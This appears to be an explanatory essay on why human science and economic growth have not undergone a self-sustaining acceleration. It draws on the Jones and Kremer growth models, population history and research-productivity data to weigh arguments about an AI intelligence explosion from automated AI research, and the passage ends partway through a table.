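# Why human scientific and organizational self-improvement has not exploded

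## The self-improvement loop and the condition for an explosion

Scientific self-improvement is the use of scientific results to make science work better. Optics research gave biologists better microscopes, engineers design new computer chips on computers, and statisticians changed how doctors run trials. Organizations do something similar when a company or laboratory redesigns how it works and uses the time saved to redesign further. In both cases part of the output becomes an input, so the process can in principle get faster and faster. Economists ask why this has not happened. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) ask too, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and human science is the nearest precedent for a system that improves itself.

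Income per person is the usual rough measure of technological progress in a leading economy. In the United States it has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, according to Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021). Charles Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) puts growth at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Within the later period, growth slowed from 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970. A constant trend fits these figures reasonably well, even though researchers in 1994 had computers, electron microscopes and far more theory than researchers in 1870.

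Growth at a constant 2% a year is exponential, since 2% of a larger economy is a larger amount. But in a self-sustaining acceleration, or "explosion", the percentage rate itself keeps rising because of the growth's own output, while all outside inputs stay fixed. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a quantity growing at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. A 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's center for technology policy, compares slow exponential growth to a savings account at 1% interest, which never makes its owner suddenly rich. The percentage growth rate rose over the very long run before about 1960 but has not risen since.

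### The argument from human history

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the classic case for an explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Many people have since questioned the "unquestionably", as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, remarks. One way to question it is to point at human history:

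1. Science and organizations already improve their own methods.
2. They have not exploded.
3. Whatever held them back would also hold back AI systems that do AI research.

Therefore AI research will not explode either.

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, has defended a version of this twice. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argued that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, even though the number of scientists was growing faster than before. By his estimates, it doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900 and rose about tenfold per 50 years in the twentieth century. He attributed the lack of acceleration to the first people in a field taking the discoveries that are both easy and important. To illustrate this, he simulated a field with a fixed stock of discoveries, each with a random importance and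 difficulty, and had researchers with equal resources choose in turn. The first researcher collected 801 points of importance on average, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet then applied the same decline to an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth less than the one before, and its rate of progress falls toward zero. This result depends heavily on his assumptions. He drew his numbers at random because, as he admits, he had no data, and if all the discoveries in a field add up to a finite total, the speed-up they can give is also finite. He also accepts that an AI with many large discoveries still ahead of it could progress exponentially at first.

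Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, extends the claim from science to civilization. People solve problems mostly with language, books, instruments and other people, so in Chollet's view it is civilization as a whole that improves itself, and it has done so for a long time. He describes the result as "measurably linear progress in our problem-solving abilities", in a passage that Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes and disputes. Chollet thinks bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions have kept the results modest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson unkindly summarized the essay as arguing that self-improving intelligence is impossible because "we, humans, don't recursively improve ourselves". This is not quite Chollet's position, since he thinks people do improve themselves recursively, through their civilization.

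Few people dispute that science improves its own methods. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding cites the software engineer Ramez Naam's point that engineers already use their latest technology to build the next generation. People disagree about whether AI would add anything new. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding also quotes, think it would, because a machine that improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

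Chollet's word "linear" drew more criticism. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He considers the claim refuted by a glance at world GDP, and Crivello makes the same objection with 500 years of income per person. They are right about GDP, but growth at a constant percentage is not an explosion either, so the second premise still holds. Part of the disagreement is also about how to measure progress, for which physics has no agreed unit. CITP's post shows the ratings of chess programs climbing in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially, so chess progress is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by computing power.

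Thorstad carefully defends the remaining premise, that the same obstacles would hold back AI. He gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will accelerate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. The claim is extraordinary and needs equally strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. Physical resources and physical laws set limits. Measured performance has also tended to rise far more slowly than the computing power used to achieve it. He compares the search for ideas to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He calls this "a feature of problems, not agents", so it would affect AI researchers too. He concedes that part of the slowdown in human research comes from how much researchers have to know, which would be less of a burden for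 AI systems. He also grants that diminishing returns may do little to stop progress that goes only a short way beyond present knowledge.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that all technological progress so far came from "essentially constant human brain architectures". The people who invented farming, science and computers could reinvest the gains in better tools, but not in larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could reinvest in the equivalents of all three. In his 2017 reply, he adds that every new human has to learn from scratch, while learned knowledge can be copied between programs. He also guesses that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up their field fifty-fold, which already assumes that most of the added speed is lost.

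If Yudkowsky is right, human history is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. An AI loop still might not explode, because even for a faster researcher, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. The outcome depends on how large the gain in speed is relative to the rise in difficulty, and comparing them takes an equation with a term for each.

### The Jones model

Most of the literature takes its equation from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied that a larger research effort should bring faster growth. Jones argued that the records of industrialized countries contradict this, and he modified the standard model to fit them. The version now in use is:

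dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For a whole economy it stands for the stock of useful ideas. For AI, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use algorithmic efficiency: the less computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability, the higher A is.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate, the percentage that has stayed near 2%.
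- L is research effort, usually in "effective researchers": research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker.
- λ (lambda) is the stepping-on-toes effect. It is the percentage by which progress rises when research effort rises by 1% at a given moment. If λ is 0.75, doubling the researchers raises progress by only 68%, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.
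- β (beta) is the fishing-out effect, the extent to which each further proportional improvement gets harder as technology advances. If β is 0, a doubling of A doubles the absolute pace of progress and leaves the percentage unchanged. If β is 1, the absolute pace no longer depends on A. Above 1, even the absolute steps get slower.

This equation already accounts for the better instruments in the opening puzzle. β is the net effect of existing technology helping researchers and easy ideas running out. If β is positive, the instruments help too little to keep the percentage from falling.

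Suppose first that the world has a fixed number of researchers forever. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate = L^λ × A^(−β)

and with L fixed and β positive, the right-hand side shrinks as A rises. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), which is 71% for a β of 0.5 and 35% for a β of 1.5. Technology goes on improving, but more and more slowly in percentage terms. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes, a constant population would rule out even steady exponential growth, let alone anything faster.

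If β were negative, each discovery would make the next proportional gain easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a constant human workforce could then produce an explosion unaided, though they find this fairly implausible. The flat American growth rate is a further reason to doubt it.

Growth becomes steady again if the research workforce grows independently of A. When L rises by n percent a year, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β) × n percent, where the additional researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ/β is 0.5, research effort that grows by 4% a year yields 2% growth. On this account, the long stretch of 2% growth depended on a growing research workforce and would have faded without it.

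Better technology has not enlarged the research workforce by itself. It makes countries richer, and richer countries spend more on research, but they also pay their researchers more. If a country spends a constant share of its income on research, spending and wages rise together, and the number of effective researchers stays the same unless the population grows. Human science has therefore had a loop from technology to better tools, but only a weak loop from technology to more researchers.

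### When the workforce grows with the technology

AI could close that second loop. In Ord's presentation, AI research labor is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same relation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They also derive it for the case where more efficient training produces a more capable system instead of more copies of the old one. This requires assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they admit is questionable.

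Write L = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. Then

dA/dt = (kA)^λ × A^(1−β) = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio of the two, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, holds a constant percentage when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His threshold is also 1, but other values of the two do not match.)

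Two invented cases show how strongly the growth rate depends on λ−β. If λ is 0.75 and β is 1.5, λ−β is −0.75, and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to about 59% of its previous value. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, λ−β is 0.3, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 23%.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 1.5 | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Growth rate after one doubling of A, fixed workforce | 35% of the starting rate | 71% |
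| Growth rate after one doubling of A, workforce proportional to A | 59% | 123% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings of A, workforce proportional to A | 0.6% | 800% |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before, workforce proportional to A | 1.68 times | 0.81 times |

If r is 0.5, closing the loop slows the decline but does not stop it, because ideas get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows.

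The column for r at 1.6 matters more for the argument from history. Growth there fades while the workforce is fixed, but the same λ and β produce an explosion once the workforce grows with the technology. As long as β is positive and the number of researchers does not respond to technology, there is no explosion at any value of r. Human science has not exploded, but we cannot tell from this alone whether r is 0.5 or 1.6. To tell, we need to measure how fast research effort and technology have each grown. In the steady state above, 2% growth needs research effort to rise by 4% a year if r is 0.5, and by only 1.25% if r is 1.6.

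Chan and colleagues note two limits of the equation. Economists have checked models like it against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates of an explosion, and taken literally, the models imply that infinite labor would produce infinite progress in finite time. It is also unclear what A means for AI, since nobody knows how to compare a system that does old tasks more cheaply with one that does new tasks.

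### Loops, automation, acceleration and infinity

People often use "recursive self-improvement" for several different things, and Cunningham and colleagues separate four of them.

A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. That is true of almost any technology, and it says nothing about speed. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons in the pile released further neutrons at every stage of the experiment. While each neutron led on average to fewer than one successor, the count leveled off each time the physicists pulled the control rod out a little further. When the average reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down. The loop had been there all along, and only its strength had changed. (Even then the neutrons grew at a constant percentage rate,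 which is short of an explosion in the sense used for technology.)

Full automation means that AI systems can do all of the research at no greater cost than people. This is not enough for an explosion, although Good treated something like it as sufficient. In the case where r is 0.5, AI systems do all of the research and progress still fades.

An explosion also doesn't require full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do. The human-only share shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. An explosion then has two requirements. The first is λη > β, where η is the percentage by which a 1% rise in A increases the research labor that a fixed stock of chips supplies. When η is 1, this is the familiar condition r > 1. The second is λμ > (1−σ)β, where μ is the percentage by which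 the human-only share shrinks for each 1% rise in A, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. In the invented case where λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, using Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the human-only share would have to shrink by more than about 0.24% for each 1% rise in A. Tadepalli finds that the slower of automation and efficiency improvement sets the pace. If the human-only share shrinks too slowly, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. If AI takes over tasks quickly but its efficiency lags, a fixed stock of chips has to spread over more and more work.

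When r is above 1, acceleration sustains itself, but it need not last. Cunningham and colleagues stress that λ, β and the other elasticities can change as technology advances, so growth can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually because computation has physical limits, but they leave open how much progress could come before then.

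Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time, which is a literal mathematical singularity. In the Jones model, accelerating growth always leads to one. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. If the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would take about 5.3 years, and A would then be infinite. Ord shows that acceleration leads to a singularity only for some forms of the equation. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), the percentage growth rate rises forever and A outgrows every exponential, yet A is finite at every date. A true singularity requires the generation time, or the time for one trip round the loop, to shrink toward zero. The model must stop describing reality by the date A becomes infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen.

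The argument from human history then comes down to its third premise, which covers many frictions at once. Thorstad's fishing-out effect is a property of the problem and is represented by β, so a change of researcher may not change it. Duplication is represented by λ and depends on how researchers share work. The slow growth of the workforce is represented by L, and it is the friction that cheap copies of an AI system would most plainly remove. Waiting for an experiment to finish has no term in the equation. Yudkowsky, whose conclusions are nearly the opposite of Thorstad's, also doubts that one law covers every case. He lists chess ratings, chip manufacturing, brain evolution and world output, finds that they follow different curves, and recommends modeling the causes behind each. The third premise may well hold for some frictions and fail for others, so it has to be tested separately for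 each one.

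## Population growth and the acceleration that ended around 1960

The second premise of the argument from history, that human improvement has not exploded, holds within living memory but is much less certain over longer periods. In estimates that the economist Michael Kremer collected, world population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by about 0.07% a year between the year 1 and 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. For most of that time, population is also the best available measure of technology, because better farming mostly increased the number of people rather than their incomes. The percentage growth rate rose for thousands of years, and one influential theory holds that growth itself raised it.

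### The loop between people and ideas

The theory is that more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output, which for most of history meant more food, keeps more people alive. It relies on the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Inventing a plow takes the same work whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

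Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the loop into equations. Let P be population, A technology as before, and s the share of output that goes to the owners of land, for which Kremer considers a third a generous estimate. The amount of land is fixed, so extra people lower output per person:

output per person = A × P^(−s)

Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when output per person is above some constant level and shrinks when it is below. Population then settles where A × P^(−s) equals that constant, which makes P proportional to A^(1/s). With s at a third, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. In the simplest version, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

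growth rate of A = g × P

where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/s times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of P = (g/s) × P

The percentage growth rate now doubles whenever population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, infinitely many fit into 2,000 years.

The simplest version sets λ to 1 and β to 0 in the Jones model, so ideas never get harder to find. In Kremer's general case, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^(λ−sβ), so growth accelerates whenever r, the ratio of λ to β, is above s, or about a third. The threshold for AI research on a fixed stock of chips is much higher, at 1, because doubling the efficiency of AI software allows only twice as many copies, while doubling technology allowed eight times as many potential inventors. Human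 population growth could therefore have accelerated for millennia at a value of r that would make an AI feedback loop fade.

### Kremer's evidence

Kremer tested the model on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. A straight line passing almost exactly through zero accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave more weight to longer periods. The table shows some of his data, with a row for 2026 from United Nations projections. Each of his growth rates is the average from that row's date to the next date in his series.

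| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Percentage points of growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41 |
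| 2026 | 8,300 | 0.83% | 0.10 |

If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant. In the rows from 1500 to 1960 it stays between 0.5 and 0.7. The earlier rows vary much more, but growth was so slow then that they barely affect the fitted line.

Kremer's other test compares regions that were isolated from one another, so it doesn't need a long series of population estimates. At the end of the last Ice Age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. Larger regions started with more people, so if people are the source of ideas, those regions should have advanced faster.

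By 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometer. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and 0.36 people per square kilometer. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, at 0.026 people per square kilometer, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology did not depend on initial population, the four regions still inhabited would rank in this order by chance only 1 time in 24.

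This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Large regions also differ from small ones in other ways, such as the variety of plants and animals that people can domesticate. The model also predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the gaps between them. When Kremer set it to reproduce the density of the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometer, less than a sixth of the estimated density.

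### The doomsday that passed

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had fitted much the same curve 33 years earlier. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population might grow faster instead of slower. They fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

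N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is population and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero, and N infinity, at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

Population kept up with the formula for more than three decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the date when the formula predicts an infinite population. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for the start of 2000, 27 billion for 2020 and about 480 billion for 1 July 2026. The actual population on 1 July 2026 was about 8.3 billion, growing at 0.83% a year, according to the UN projections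 in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The predicted date of infinite population has now passed, and the growth rate is far below its 1963 peak of 2.28% (StatisticsTimes, *World population*, 2025).

Kremer's regression shows the same break. It implies that population should take about 48 years to grow from two billion to four billion, and it actually took about 45. The next doubling should have taken 24 years but took nearly 50. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the date when population reached eight billion in 2023.

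### Why the loop broke

The link from output to population failed, though it had once been strong. The economists Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration weakens this link. Population can grow only so fast, even when food is plentiful, while the growth rate of technology keeps rising with the number of people. Eventually technology grows faster than population, and income per person starts to rise. Above a certain income, families have fewer children, partly because higher wages mean parents give up more income when they spend time on children. A theory by Oded Galor and David Weil, which *Biogeography and Economic Development* (2002) summarizes, adds that technological progress leads parents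 to have fewer children and educate them more. This fall in births is part of the demographic transition, the decline in birth and death rates as countries develop.

Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed stopping population growth by reducing the average family to a little over two children. In Kremer's explanation, growth slows without such a plan as incomes rise. The UN now expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the change as a cancelled singularity, because the economy could still turn people into ideas and ideas into money but no longer turned money into more people.

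Growth continued without the link, and its steadiness is harder to explain than it may seem. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. If the number of researchers had grown only as fast as the population, the Jones model would predict a large slowdown in income growth.

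A rising share of people went into research and people spent longer in school, which also helped make up the difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that the number of American researchers grew 100-fold over seven decades, or about 6.8% a year, many times faster than the population.

Neither the share of people in research nor the length of schooling can rise forever. If the number of researchers grows by 6.8% a year and population by 0.7%, the share of people in research doubles about every 12 years. At that rate, a country that started with 1% of its people in research would have everyone in research after about 80 years. Schooling is limited because years in school come out of working life. Poorer countries can delay the limit on research for the world as a whole by training more of their people as researchers. But once both trends stop, long-run growth in the Jones model falls to r times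 the population growth rate. If r is 1, that would be 0.83% a year at today's population growth, and it would fall toward zero as population approached its peak.

The rising share also makes r hard to estimate from this history. Kremer combined the long acceleration with modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population. His result corresponds to a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, so r is 2, well above the threshold for AI. But this estimate counts the whole population as the research workforce. If research effort grew by more than 2% a year, r would be below 1.

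### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Not everyone accepts that growth accelerated smoothly. The economist Robin Hanson describes it as a few long periods of exponential growth with a jump between each and the next. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, fitted three such modes to estimates of total world output over two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. (The world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. Hanson's explanation is that the transition to industry was still only partway through.)

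Hanson's model differed from the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola. Some of this improvement comes from the model's additional adjustable parameters, which let a curve follow any data more closely. Hanson also estimated that, if the pattern continued, output in a further growth mode might double every one to three weeks.

Ben Garfinkel challenged Kremer's data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also reran the regression using only data up to 1700, allowing the growth rate to depend on population raised to some power b. His confidence interval for b ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0 (exponential growth) and excludes Kremer's value of 1. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains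 the record at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He also finds it suspicious that Kremer's model leaves so little room for energy sources, institutions and culture, which historians usually emphasize.

Roodman replied in the comments that b does not have to be 1. With any value above 0, growth is faster than exponential and output reaches infinity at a finite date. His own paper models world output since 10,000 BC with random shocks that carry over from one period to the next, and it estimates b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. When extrapolated, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, which Roodman says would conflict with the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

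Garfinkel agreed that the more important test is whether b is above 0. Roodman is open to jumps. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10% chance of output as high as that of 1820. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) also finds steps, concluding that productivity in the distant past rose in straight lines, with the slope increasing around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

Roodman's estimate doesn't solve the problem with the ancient data, because his figures for early output rely on much the same kind of guesswork. Garfinkel's criticism therefore seriously undermines the claim that population drove a smooth acceleration over 10,000 years. It is a much weaker defense of the second premise. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks someone who believed in two past jumps should put the chance of another above 50%.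 It is still uncertain whether a feedback loop caused this speed-up, as an explosion in the strict sense requires, or a few unusual changes did.

### Copies in place of births

A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Once a company has trained an AI system that can do research, it can start another by loading the same software onto more chips, and it can run as many copies as its computing power allows. With more money it can buy more chips, so output can turn into researchers again. Alexander thinks AI might revive the old loop this way, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* draws a similar conclusion from idea-based models of growth.

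Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. They count in tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. OpenAI alone, they estimate, has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. To find out how many tokens make up a day's work, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives

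10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per day's work. At 5 million tokens the workforce is 2 million, and at 50,000 it is 200 million.

The calculation assumes that AI systems have reached the level of expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assumes that all of the company's token output goes to research and none to customers, and it treats the tokens from an eight-hour run as equal to a human expert's day. The range of 2 million to 200 million reflects only uncertainty about the token count. If customers take nine-tenths of the compute and an expert system needs ten times as much compute per token, the central estimate falls to 200,000 and the low one to 20,000. Even the low figure is several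 times the size of today's research staffs, but the calculation does not address whether so many researchers could all be useful at once.

An AI workforce could also grow much faster than a human one. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If those rates continued, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after about 8 to 25 months. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so a fixed stock of chips would take longer to support the same increase.

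AI has no obvious counterpart to the demographic transition. Getting richer led families to want fewer children, but it does not by itself make a company want fewer AI researchers. A company might still sell most of its compute to customers instead of using it for research, and a shortage of chips would limit how many AI researchers it could run, no matter how much money it had.

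## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Extra researchers, human or artificial, help less if each finds less than earlier ones did. When the workforce grows in proportion to the technology, an explosion needs returns to research effort (r) above 1. Kremer's population data gave an r of about 2, but he counted everyone alive as a researcher. Counts of actual research effort imply an r of about 0.3 for the American economy, which is too low for an explosion, and about 5 for computer chips, which is well above the threshold.

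### Measuring research productivity

The best-known counts come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which they had circulated as a working paper in 2017. (The Jones is Charles Jones, whose growth model this literature uses.) They define

research productivity = percentage growth rate of the technology / number of effective researchers

If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, and decades later it takes 2,000 to produce the same growth, research productivity has halved. Many growth models assume that research productivity stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. Bloom and colleagues test this assumption.

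"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The spending includes equipment and materials as well as salaries, so one "effective researcher" is an amount of research spending equal to that average income. Dividing by a wage instead of a price index matters because a constant share of a growing economy's income buys more and more goods but the same number of people. With a price index, research productivity would appear to fall even if a constant number of people kept growth steady.

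Less talented researchers usually earn less, so each adds less to research spending and counts as less than one effective researcher. This also answers a common objection from Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whom Fort and colleagues cite in work discussed below, that average productivity falls when research expands because less suitable people move into it.

Bloom and colleagues set λ, the parameter for the stepping-on-toes effect, to 1, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress at a given moment. They admit that duplication could make the true value lower. They argue that duplication matters more when research expands suddenly than when it expands over decades, and that nobody agrees on the right number. Even if they halved the growth of research effort, which they call an extreme adjustment, research productivity would still fall.

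### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor chip doubles about every two years. This is 35% a year if growth compounds continuously, or 41% from one year to the next. They treat the 35% as constant from 1971 to 2014 and add up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Divided by the wage, that spending rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by this measure of research, therefore fell by a factor of 18 in 43 years. That is about 6.8% a year, or a halving every ten years.

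The exact factor depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so much of Intel's later research may have had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues weight each company's research by the percentage of its patents that are for semiconductors, the factor drops to 8. A broader count gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, which is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

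"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares crop yields per acre with public and private research spending from 1969 to 2009. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Research on better corn seeds grew 23-fold while yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, it fell by a factor of 12. Cotton is an exception, since its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year on this broader measure.

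Research productivity in medicine has to be measured in different units because life expectancy rises in a straight line, by about 1.8 years per decade in the United States since 1950. Bloom and colleagues measure output as years of life saved, and effort as the number of publications on a disease or the number that report clinical trials. For heart disease, years saved per trial publication fell 25-fold between 1968 and 2011. For all cancers together, years saved per trial publication fell about fivefold between 1975 and 2006, but years saved per publication of any kind fell only by a factor of 1.2. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterward. From 1985 to 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people by each cancer trial publication dropped from more than eight to just over one. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas in some fields may get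 easier to find before they get harder.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also counts new drugs. The number that American regulators approve each year shows little trend, while research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of that level by 2014.

The company data are broader but less convincing. For publicly traded American companies since 1980, Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker by the company's research effort. Averaged over these measures, research productivity fell by about 9% a year. It rose in 12% to 22% of companies, depending on how many decades of data a company needed to be included. But a company's sales growth can slow for many reasons unrelated to ideas, such as a saturated market.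 The 9% annual decline is also much steeper than in the economy as a whole, where research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s.

All these cases could mislead if every product runs into diminishing returns while people keep inventing new ones, as when electric power followed steam. Economy-wide figures mostly avoid this problem because they include new products. Here the measure of progress is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort in the United States grew 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while growth in total factor productivity fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, a little over 5% a year.

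These figures leave out foreign research and include spending on music, books and movies, but no plausible correction would turn a 41-fold fall into a rise. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund (2020) extended the method beyond the United States and found a similar result.

### Why chips would pass the test for an explosion

Chip research lost productivity faster than research in the economy as a whole, so it may seem that chip ideas are running out faster. The opposite is true, because chips also improved far more. What matters for the Jones model is how much harder research gets for each step forward, which is what β, the fishing-out effect, measures. With λ set to 1, the model gives

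research productivity = constant × A^(−β)

so research productivity falls β times as fast as technology rises:

β = rate of decline in research productivity / rate of progress

For chips, this ratio is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the economy, it is about 5/1.5, or 3.4 by Bloom and colleagues' more exact calculation. A given percentage gain became about 15% harder to achieve with each doubling of chip density, and more than ten times harder with each doubling of the economy's productivity.

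| Case | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
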